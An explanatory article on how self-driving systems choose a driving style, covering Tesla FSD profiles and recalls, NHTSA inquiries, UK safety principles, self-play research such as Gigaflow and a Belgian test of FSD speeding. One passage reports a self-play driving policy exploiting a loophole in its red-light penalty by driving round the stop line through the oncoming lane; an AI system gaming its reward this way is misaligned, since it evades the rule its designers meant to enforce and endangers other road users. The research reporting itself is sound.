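Tesla owners can choose how their car drives by picking from a few named profiles in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software steers, brakes, changes lanes and takes exits on the way to a destination, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when necessary.

Tesla's driving profiles cover choices that are usually legal either way, such as when to move over for an exit. At times they have also covered choices where some drivers break the law, such as whether to stop completely at an empty junction.

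### From Assertive to Mad Max

Tesla introduced three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in October 2021. The profiles changed the car's following distance, acceleration and lane changes, according to Not a Tesla App, a site that follows the company's software. Tesla soon withdrew them and brought them back about three months later, Gizmodo Australia reported. On-screen text in the car described Assertive as following more closely and changing lanes more often. An Assertive car would also stay in passing lanes, according to Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk*, although cruising in them is prohibited on most US highways. It would also make rolling stops, passing stop signs slowly without halting. Two of the three profiles did this, according to Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*.

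The names later became Chill, Standard and Hurry. An earlier edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, described Chill as a relaxed style with few lane changes and Hurry as a more urgent one. Owners could also set a speed offset, the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit, so a driver could choose few lane changes and a speed 10% above the limit.

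In October 2025 Tesla added the Mad Max profile, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Tesla had made the slowest profile, Sloth, the default and had defined all five profiles in the manual for the first time. The table follows the wording of the newer edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

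| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent |

The newer edition of Tesla's manual no longer describes following distance for each profile. Tesla writes only that FSD maintains a gap to the car in front, so an owner can't tell from the manual whether Mad Max follows more closely than Chill. There is no separate setting for the gap either, whereas openpilot's personalities change it. The speed offset is also gone, although Tesla still describes one for older Model S cars and for the Dutch market. Owners can still choose separately from the profile whether the car uses carpool lanes, and they can start or cancel a lane change with the indicator.

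Each profile combines speed with lane-change frequency, so an owner who wants to go faster also has to accept more frequent lane changes. Drivers can easily switch profiles with a scroll button on the steering wheel, but the traits that a profile combines often don't go together in real drivers. In the MAVERIC experiment, more aggressive drivers changed lanes more often but did not follow slower cars more closely. No profile suits a driver who likes both a long following gap and brisk overtaking.

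In every profile, FSD also uses the posted limit, the speed of surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas. If the driver enters no destination, the car either suggests one or takes "the most probable driving path". A car that based that probability on what most drivers do would head for the exit where sixty of a hundred drivers move over.

Sloth is the only profile that Tesla defines by the speed limit ("at or below the speed limit", in later wording from Tesla). Standard matches the flow of traffic, which on the highways around Ann Arbor would mean speeding. Tesla North writes that many first-time users are alarmed when the car exceeds the limit soon after they switch the system on, and suggests that the new default will reassure them and may help Tesla with regulators.

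### A rolling stop with seven conditions

The rolling stop was one common habit that Tesla wrote down exactly. The details are in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator. The car would pass through a junction without stopping only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The owner's profile settings allowed it.
2. Every road into the junction had a stop sign (an all-way stop).
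3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph, or 2.5 m/s.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla first released this function in October 2020. NHTSA met with the company to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla disabled the function with a software update that it began sending out in February, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. After the update, the cars were supposed to stop completely at every all-way stop.

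Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). According to the recall report, the function could operate at up to 5.6 mph, nearly three times that speed. Even so, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 5.6 mph stops in about 80 cm, so Musk's argument is reasonable as long as the software has detected everyone.

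The conditions about other road users are the weakness, because they depend on what the software detects. If it misses a cyclist, the car rolls through the junction as if it were empty. Under a rule to stop every time, the car stops even when the software has missed someone, and the cameras have longer to find them. Stopping also helps other drivers, because people at an all-way stop usually take turns in the order they arrive, and a car that never quite stops makes it harder to tell whose turn it is.

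In the recall report, Tesla estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect, because the defect was rolling through stop signs, which the function was designed to do. Many human drivers do the same, most of them probably less carefully, but it is still illegal.

The gap between common practice and law is a problem for any policy that learns from recordings. Suppose that 70 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 2 m/s and 30 stop. Minimizing squared error gives the mean speed, 1.4 m/s, and minimizing absolute error gives the median, 2 m/s. A policy that models the two behaviors separately and picks the more likely one also rolls through at 2 m/s. At the motorway exit, both actions were legal. Here, all three methods break the law, so a developer who wants the car to stop has to filter the recordings or add something else, such as a rule or a penalty.

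Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because its engineers had built it as a separate function with explicit conditions. A habit that a network has learned from recordings cannot be switched off this way. In February 2023, a year after the update, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported examples of unsafe behaviour, including going straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop. Fortune does not explain why cars still failed to stop. The cause could have been a learned habit or a failure to recognise a sign.

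### Red lights, wrong lanes and speeding

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it covers about 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports mostly describe cars entering a junction against a red light or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with another vehicle. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

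Hardly any driver wants a car to do these things, so they look like errors rather than preferences or copied habits. Some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely, which suggests that they misread the signal or responded to the wrong one.

Because FSD requires supervision, NHTSA holds the human driver responsible for obeying traffic law. It is therefore examining whether the car warns the driver of what the car is about to do and leaves enough time to prevent it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings as examples of the alleged defect, but not speeding. By 3 December, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, and total reports, including those from crashes and the media, from 58 to 80.

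In January 2026, Tesla asked the regulator for more time, saying it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to traffic violations, so the number is not a count of offences. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February. Tesla also warned that it could process only ten incidents a week for the most detailed questions and would need a second extension. Its general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Regulators point out that many drivers in these accidents reported getting no warning.

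The investigation has no publicly reported outcome. NHTSA has a separate investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, which it has raised to its highest level, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

Mad Max raises the question of common practice more directly. Within days of its release, drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted limits. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), NHTSA said that the human driver was fully responsible for complying with traffic laws and that the agency was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information". This contact is an inquiry rather than a formal defect investigation. Tesla has published no detailed answer, and the profile is still in the manual.

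Placing the responsibility on the driver is plausible when the driver has chosen a profile named Mad Max and can see the speedometer. It is less convincing for Standard, whose description doesn't tell the driver that matching the traffic may mean speeding. It doesn't work at all for Tesla's driverless taxis, and one of the two models, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that the taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and counts four incidents, none involving a crash. The regulator has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

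### What a takeover says about the driver's wishes

Tesla's profiles let drivers express their preferences only coarsely, and the company plans to add a finer way. In July 2026, an FSD user complained that his car often left the carpool lane or the fast lane when it shouldn't, and ended up in a queue while the left lane kept moving. Musk replied that cars would begin to remember each driver's specific interventions and adapt to personal preferences (IT之家, *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶*, 2026).

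Musk did not explain how this would work. *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* (赵, 2026) reports that Tesla has not disclosed whether the system will learn separate preferences for drivers who share a car, whether the learning will happen in the car or on Tesla's servers, or when the feature will arrive. *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, from the Chinese outlet 智能车参考, predicts a small layer of personal preferences on top of a base model that all cars share, but this is the outlet's own interpretation.

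Takeovers have an advantage over recordings of ordinary driving. People often want a car to drive more defensively than they do themselves, and a takeover is a reaction to being driven. But this advantage ends once the driver has control. The driver then goes back to ordinary manual driving, so a car that copied the next few seconds could learn to leave a one-second gap from someone who braked because they wanted a two-second gap.

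The reason for a takeover also matters. Suppose the user who complained steers back into the left lane. He may dislike queues, while another owner would rather stay in the lane the car chose. The car may have made a mistake, for example by leaving a carpool lane that he was entitled to use and that led to his exit. Or he may want to cruise in a passing lane where that is illegal. He steers the same way in all three cases, but Tesla should correct the mistake in every car, apply the preference only to his, and not learn the illegal habit at all.

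Comparing drivers can help identify matters of taste. If half of them take over from the car at a given place and the other half don't, taste is a likely explanation. If nearly everyone takes over, the car may be making an error there, and 赵 describes this as a way for Tesla to find faults in its software. But nearly everyone may also exceed the speed limit at the same place. Tesla can't tell from drivers' agreement alone whether the car made an error or most people are breaking the law, so it has to check the behaviour against the law separately.

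Tesla already has such a check for carpool lanes. With the setting on "Auto", the car counts the people on board with the cabin camera and considers the time and place before using the lane. An owner can also choose "Yes", which makes the car use the lane wherever there is one.

Recent software also shows a menu after each takeover where the driver can select the reason. This should help distinguish software errors from driver preferences if people answer carefully, but the menu is persistent, so a driver in traffic may tap any option to dismiss it. Drivers are also unlikely to report that they took over to speed. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports that it remains unclear whether Tesla's software will treat rule-bending interventions as preferences.

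Parking is a much easier case, and it may be the most common one. In June 2026 Musk wrote that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" for interventions, and that future versions would remember where people like to park, according to LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026). He gave no figures. An owner who moves the car to the same side of the driveway every evening shows a clear preference, usually without affecting anyone else. No two lane changes in traffic happen in quite the same circumstances, so the car would have to work out which circumstances mattered.

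### Streaks and silence

A system that learns from interventions will probably also learn from their absence, because a trip without a takeover looks like approval. But taking over is a nuisance, so drivers put up with small annoyances. A simple model is that a driver intervenes only if

$$C(\text{car's choice})-C(\text{driver's choice})>k$$

where $C$ is the cost to the driver, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and $k$ is the cost of taking over. Take the driver who prefers a two-second gap, and measure costs in units of the nuisance of one extra second. With the earlier formula for danger and nuisance, a gap of $h$ seconds costs this driver $(h-2)^2/h$ more than the preferred gap. If $k$ is 0.1, they accept anything from 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without intervening. If $k$ rises to 0.5, the range grows to between 1.2 and 3.3 seconds. A gap of 1.3 seconds would then go uncorrected, although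 the driver likes it no better than before.

Tesla has given drivers a reason to raise $k$ by counting a "streak" of miles driven without a manual takeover. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes how far people go to protect their streaks. David Moss, the driver in the headline, posted a video in which his car hits a large pothole and then passes a do-not-enter sign to reach its parking place. Taking over would have ended his streak, so his failure to intervene at the sign is only weak evidence that he approved, and his approval would not make the manoeuvre legal.

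Other drivers avoid having a takeover recorded by unbuckling their seat belt or pressing the park button while the car is moving. If Tesla records these actions as something other than takeovers, it also loses the driver's complaint about how the car was driving. The manual, though, says takeovers "are expected".

Streaks may also discourage some corrections more than others. Pressing the brake cancels FSD and ends the streak. The manual does not list the accelerator among the ways to cancel, and even suggests pressing it lightly when the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. A driver who finds the car too timid can therefore press the accelerator and keep the streak, while one who finds it too bold has to brake and lose it, unless there is time to choose a slower profile. If Tesla treated uninterrupted miles as approval, its cars would tend to become bolder than their drivers want.

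Rewarding drivers for not intervening makes little sense for a company that wants to learn from their interventions. However, Tesla has not announced that it will learn from streaks, and it could partly correct for the reward's effect, for example by giving less weight to cases where a driver doesn't intervene and would have lost a long streak by doing so.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport, British law already judges people's driving by this standard. The act applies to cars that can drive themselves without a human monitoring them, so it would not cover supervised FSD.

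The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in *Automated vehicles* on 17 June 2026. *Automated vehicles* explains that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. In workshops, members of the public accepted the standard more readily once they understood this, though they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The department replies that nobody has defined one, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark.

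The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour. The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but expects too few self-driving cars on British roads in the coming years to test whether they meet one. It mentions a more concrete Dutch proposal, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

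Two of the ten draft principles apply directly to learned policies. Principle 1 requires self-driving vehicles to follow traffic laws, including speed limits, and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads. Under principle 10, data from human drivers should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". Data from the drivers around Ann Arbor would not meet principle 10 because of where they drove and how fast. A profile that exceeded the limit would violate principle 1 no matter who had selected it, and a regulated company would be responsible instead of the person in the car.

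The condition about traffic rules is hard to apply, and the draft does not specify how. A developer could discard all data from every driver who ever speeds, which might leave very few drivers, or discard only the moments when they speed. The second method keeps those drivers' lane changes and following gaps, including any habits that go with being in a hurry.

Following distance shows how much the choice could matter. The Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least two seconds on roads with fast traffic. None of the six drivers whom Brackstone and colleagues recorded near Southampton averaged two seconds on a congested motorway, though six is a tiny sample. If this advice counts as a traffic rule, a policy could not learn to follow it by copying any of them. A car that kept two seconds would also stand out among such drivers, and one respondent warned that people may drive more aggressively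 around cars that seem too cautious.

The standard doesn't settle every disagreement between drivers. Among the hundred drivers at the motorway exit, those who change lanes a kilometre early and those who wait for a larger gap can all be careful and competent. The law rules out cutting across at the last moment, but the choice among the remaining options still depends on a passenger's preference or a developer's default.

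The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full legal framework to be in place by late 2027. The condition on human data would have little effect on a developer that trained its policy without recordings of people, but its cars would still have to match careful and competent drivers.

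## Gigaflow and driving learned without human examples

Researchers at Apple have trained a driving policy without any recordings of people. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which a single neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The network learns by self-play, practising with copies of itself as programs for chess and Go have done.

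Self-play uses no human demonstrations, so it avoids the problem of demonstrations that conflict. Engineers instead have to define good driving as a reward. The policy still needs practice with people who drive differently, so Gigaflow varies how simulated road users behave by giving each one a slightly different reward.

### A reward instead of recordings

Training repeats these steps in 38,400 simulated worlds at once.

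1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps, which it also stretches, skews or mirrors.
2. It gives each of them a destination, up to three waypoints and a set of reward weights.
3. Every 0.3 seconds, the network chooses an action for each road user. It receives the nearby map, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 others, but not their destinations or weights.
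4. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network expected, and less likely if it led to less.

The reward is the sum of nine terms.

| Term | Effect on the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Adds 1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed, but the required precision varies from 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | Subtracts for hitting something, more at higher speed | 0 to 3 |
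| Road edge | Subtracts for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Subtracts for strong or abruptly changing acceleration | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Adds for following the lane in its permitted direction, near a preferred line | Varies, with the line up to 0.5 m from the centre |
| Red light | Subtracts for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Reversing | Subtracts for driving backwards | Varies |
| Speed | Adds a little for moving along the lane | Fixed |
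| Time | Subtracts a very small amount while the car is moving | Fixed |

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of about $5 per million km, the run costs about $8,000.

The simulator also makes some road users unreliable, so that the policy can't count on everyone else to drive sensibly. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

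### High scores with less human-like driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three closed-loop benchmarks without training it on any of them. Engineers had designed or trained each earlier system for the benchmark it was tested on.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (the Longest6 routes) | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

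On Waymax, Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 4.59% for a policy cloned from recorded drivers. But Gigaflow's policy was farther from the human path, averaging 5.87 m away compared with 2.26 m for the clone. openpilot's on-policy training had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It improved the driving but made it a worse prediction of what people did.

The paper describes these results as driving "amidst human drivers", which overstates them. In both nuPlan and Waymax, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars' speed, mainly by keeping a gap to whatever was in front. The cars in Waymax followed the paths of recorded drivers, but no person decided when to brake or give way.

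A separate Waymo benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Gigaflow scores 0.62, roughly halfway between a policy that leaves every vehicle parked (0.50) and recorded human driving (0.72). Its largest shortfall relative to people is in speed. This is impressive for a policy that has never received human data, but I would not call it human driving, and a policy does not have to drive like a human to achieve Gigaflow's collision results or benchmark totals.

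### Driving style as a set of weights

The network receives each road user's weights as an input, so a single policy can produce many driving styles. Changing those weights after training changes the style.

A red light shows how a number becomes a style. Suppose a car has one goal left, just beyond the junction. Reaching it is worth 1, and every 0.3-second step of delay multiplies that value by 0.999. Waiting $n$ steps therefore costs

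$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

If we ignore the other reward terms and the risk of a crash, a car gets more reward by running the light when its red-light weight is lower than the reward it would lose by waiting. A ten-second wait loses 0.033. The simulator spreads the weights evenly between 0 and 1, so about 3% of cars would run the light. For a one-minute wait, the share would be 18%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less because of this tendency to run longer ones, and report that the policy also waits at longer lights.

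Setting styles this way avoids the main problem with StyleDrive's labels, which partly described the traffic. Gigaflow draws the weights at random before the drive begins, so a low comfort weight can't result from an empty road or a queue. Any consistent difference in driving between high and low weights comes from the weights.

The weights are less convenient as controls for a passenger. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia and tested its weights in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Cars with collision weights below 0.1 crashed more. Pairs in which both cars had weights that low made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. However, the weight on the penalty for leaving the road had no visible effect above 0.25, or across the top three quarters of its range.

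Weights can also have side effects. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random settings in nuPlan scenes, the preferred position within the lane explained more of the variation between paths than any other setting. A car with a half-metre preference for the right side of its lane tends to choose the left lane, where it has more room before the road edge.

The reward has no term for following distance. A passenger who wants a two-second gap can't set it directly, and would have to try different weights for collisions and comfort until the car kept that gap. Engineers could add a term for time headway, but they would then have to decide what values it should take. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to match an ideal recorded driver, but someone would have to choose that driver, and the difficulties of inferring rewards from people would return.

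### Which habits appear without examples

In one of Gigaflow's tests, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the lane farthest from the opening only sometimes got through. After 90 million km, all of them did, without incident. The researchers also saw cars take turns merging, although the reward doesn't include a term for taking turns. Penalties for collisions and the delay a blocked road causes everyone seem to be enough to produce orderly merging.

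Rewards like these can't determine which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two cars meet on a road without markings, and each keeps to its own right with probability $p$. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, so the probability of success is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This is one half at $p=0.5$ and rises to 1 at both $p=0$ and $p=1$. If the policy starts out slightly more likely to keep left, training will make it always keep left. It will then pass copies of itself safely every time, but drive head-on toward every human who keeps right.

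Gigaflow's policy learns which side of the road to drive on from its maps, which give each lane a permitted direction, and from the reward for following that direction. Mirroring a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy practises both. This probably helps on nuPlan, which includes recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

Sisask and colleagues tested several other habits. They trained their policy on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to use it in a real car, and then watched it drive through scenes they had constructed.

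In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it moved to the correct lane before turning. For right turns it nearly always changed lanes almost immediately, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. Nobody chose this difference, and the researchers don't explain it.

In 63 scenes, a car on a side road with a yield line approached a junction or roundabout at the same time as a car on the main road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The reward had no term for yielding at a line, so the policy had developed its own way of deciding which car goes first.

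The missing term is hard to write. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way for a program to determine whether a car has yielded. Even the simple penalty for red lights had a loophole, because the stop line covered only the lanes entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane.

These policies are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and drive much worse on CARLA, so more training might remove some faults. It is also unclear how Gigaflow learned to stop at stop signs, which it almost always does. The main text of its paper mentions a penalty for running them, but the appendix describes a penalty only for red lights. More practice alone is unlikely to teach a policy that a line on the road means "give way" if ignoring the line carries no penalty.

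### A small pull towards human driving

Recordings can supply a convention that is hard to write as a reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first cloned a reference policy $\tau$ from 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the reference:

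$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Training minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$ with two parts. The first is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The second is a sum, weighted by $\lambda$, that is large when the new policy rarely takes an action that the reference policy takes often. In the highlighted version, $\lambda$ was only 0.06.

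On the unmarked road, a small weight can be enough, because the reward is the same whether the cars all keep left or all keep right. If the reference always keeps right, the sum equals $-\log p$, which is 0.69 for an undecided policy and 0 for one that always keeps right, so the penalty tips the policy to the right. The penalty has to act early, because once nearly all the simulated cars keep left, a car that moves to the right will crash.

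| | Self-play alone | Self-play with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement from the human path, training scenes | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| Collisions, policy controls every car, training scenes | 3.97% | 2.98% |
| Collisions, other cars replay recorded humans, new scenes | 27.30% | 14.65% |
| Reached the goal, other cars replay recorded humans, new scenes | 67.4% | 76.3% |

The pull matters most when the other cars are not copies of the policy. Even with it, the policy collided in one scene out of seven, which is far too many. The cloned reference collided about as often in the same test (14.4%) but reached its goal only 44% of the time. Self-play therefore made the policy much better at reaching its goal, and the recordings made it less dangerous to others.

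In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report lower collision rates from a larger experiment, which trained a policy for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms. Their own reward covered only three outcomes: reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. In scenarios with replayed humans, adding 30 minutes of human data cut the rate of collisions caused by the policy from 2.1% to 0.7%. It also raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and the researchers' videos show larger following gaps and more yielding at junctions.

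Despite this improvement, the share of scenarios the policy completed without any failure hardly changed (96.7% before and 96.8% after), because it left the road more often (in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%). The human data mostly affected how the policy drove. For example, the policy had learned to rush when trained on the reward alone, finishing an episode in 3.8 seconds on average, and with human data it took 6.4 seconds.

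Thirty minutes of driving can't include many drivers. It may be enough to show that people keep right and don't race to every goal, but not how following distances vary between people. *SPACeR* (2025) instead anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. Such a model could include more of that variety, but the policy would still need an input specifying which driver to resemble.

### Styles and variety in newer systems

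Gigaflow's policy receives exact positions and a map, while a real car has to rely on its sensors. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines style settings with driving from camera images. Its policy practises inside a learned world model that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change. The reward depends on whether the policy is set to conservative, moderate or aggressive.

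Rewards for different styles can have different scales, so the style with the largest rewards could dominate training. *Crisp-Drive* therefore scores each drive relative to others in its group, as TrajHF does. This gives each style a similar influence on the shared network.

On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, the system completes 63.2% of routes successfully, 10.5 percentage points more than the best world-model system that Han and colleagues compared it with. This is evidence that a policy with several styles can drive competently from cameras, at least by the standard of similar systems. The success rate doesn't show how differently the three settings drive, or whether a passenger would recognise them.

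*MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses variety for another purpose. Its system first learns from recordings, then trains among simulated vehicles that react to it. A diversity reward encourages those vehicles to differ in measures such as acceleration, time to collision and when they change lane. The policy therefore has to handle traffic that includes both early and late lane changers, but the passenger gets no new setting.

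### When every other driver is a copy

In self-play, all the cars are driven by the same network. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that such cars may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. If two cars at 20 m/s brake equally hard and the one behind reacts within 0.3 seconds, a 6 m gap is enough to avoid a collision. The Highway Code's two-second gap would be 40 m at that speed. A person driving in front of such a car would think it was tailgating, and a person driving behind it might not be able to stop in time when it brakes.

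In a long simulated test, Gigaflow's cars travelled an average of 3 million km between incidents, which is its best-known safety figure. American drivers average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police. But all 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy with cautious settings, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement. The figure therefore shows how reliably cautious copies of the policy avoid one another, and it can't support a comparison with people driving among people.

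On CARLA, where the Tartu policy drove with other partners, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but neither made room for the other, so they stayed there. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate. The 59% of main-road cars that gave way are a similar concern, because a human on the main road would normally expect the car on the side road to wait.

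Gigaflow's varied weights and unreliable drivers should reduce this dependence, and its CARLA results suggest that they do. But *SHRED* (2026) notes that cars, cyclists and pedestrians in Gigaflow all follow the same vehicle dynamics, and that their differences come mainly from inputs to one shared network. A driver who waves someone through, or who refuses to let anyone in after a long queue, may not behave like any agent those inputs can produce.

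Replaying recorded humans is only a partial test because they never react, like the other cars in NAVSIM. Researchers could have people drive the other cars in a simulator, as PersonaDrive did to record driving styles, and see whether those people can predict what the self-play car will do.

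## Tesla's software in Belgium and the test of a new place

Gigaflow's designers could mirror a map to give their policy practice on the other side of the road. A company that trains on recordings depends on where people have driven its cars, and it learns how well its system works in another country when it starts selling it there. Tesla began doing this in the European Union in 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April, and in June Belgium became the fifth European country to allow it, according to Belga's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* (2026).

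### Three days around Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested the software that summer. According to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*, the tests ran from 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July and covered about 400 km. The group published its report on 24 September. Some press coverage dates from November, so the tests can seem more recent than they are.

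The group used one Model 3 with version 14.2.2.6 of the software, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). It set the speed offset to zero and switched off "contextual max speed", which adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings. It tested mainly in 30 km/h zones, home zones (residential streets with a 20 km/h limit) and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists.

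| Type of street | Number tested | Car exceeded the limit | Average speed figure where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 29 segments | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Home zones, limit 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | 26 km/h |

Accounts differ on what the 44 km/h figure means. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the group's own summary, calls it the average speed in the cases where the car broke the limit. Carscoops describes the 36-page report more specifically, saying that the group averaged the highest speeds from each of the 16 segments. The car may have reached those speeds only briefly. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, says the car cruised at 50 km/h through 90% of the zones, but 50 km/h was the limit shown on the car's screen, and 90% was the share of segments where the displayed limit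 was wrong.

The distinction also affects the group's warning about pedestrians. Johanna.be, citing the World Health Organization, says a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. If 44 km/h is an average of peak speeds, the comparison describes the risk at the most dangerous moment on each street.

Red lights and slower cars ahead could have hidden some of the speeding. On stretches with neither, the car exceeded the limit 59% of the time and the speed figure rose to about 46 km/h, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. The group tested only one car, with one version of the software, on 29 segments. Even if it had picked the segments at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 38% and 72%. Still, 16 streets are enough to show that the fault is common around Brussels.

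On the six cycle streets, the car never displayed the correct 30 km/h limit, and it repeatedly tried to pass cyclists. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) relays a list from the European Cyclists' Federation that includes four attempts to overtake the same cyclist. The supervising driver stopped all four.

The group also recorded that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them before it had to. It would wait for a cyclist at a crossing, even though the same software had tried to pass one illegally.

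### Four explanations for the same speed

A car could drive at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone for at least four reasons. The software may have missed the sign. It may have read the sign but relied on a map that lacks the limit. Someone may have set the software to exceed the limit. Or the policy may have learned its speed from drivers elsewhere on streets that look like this one.

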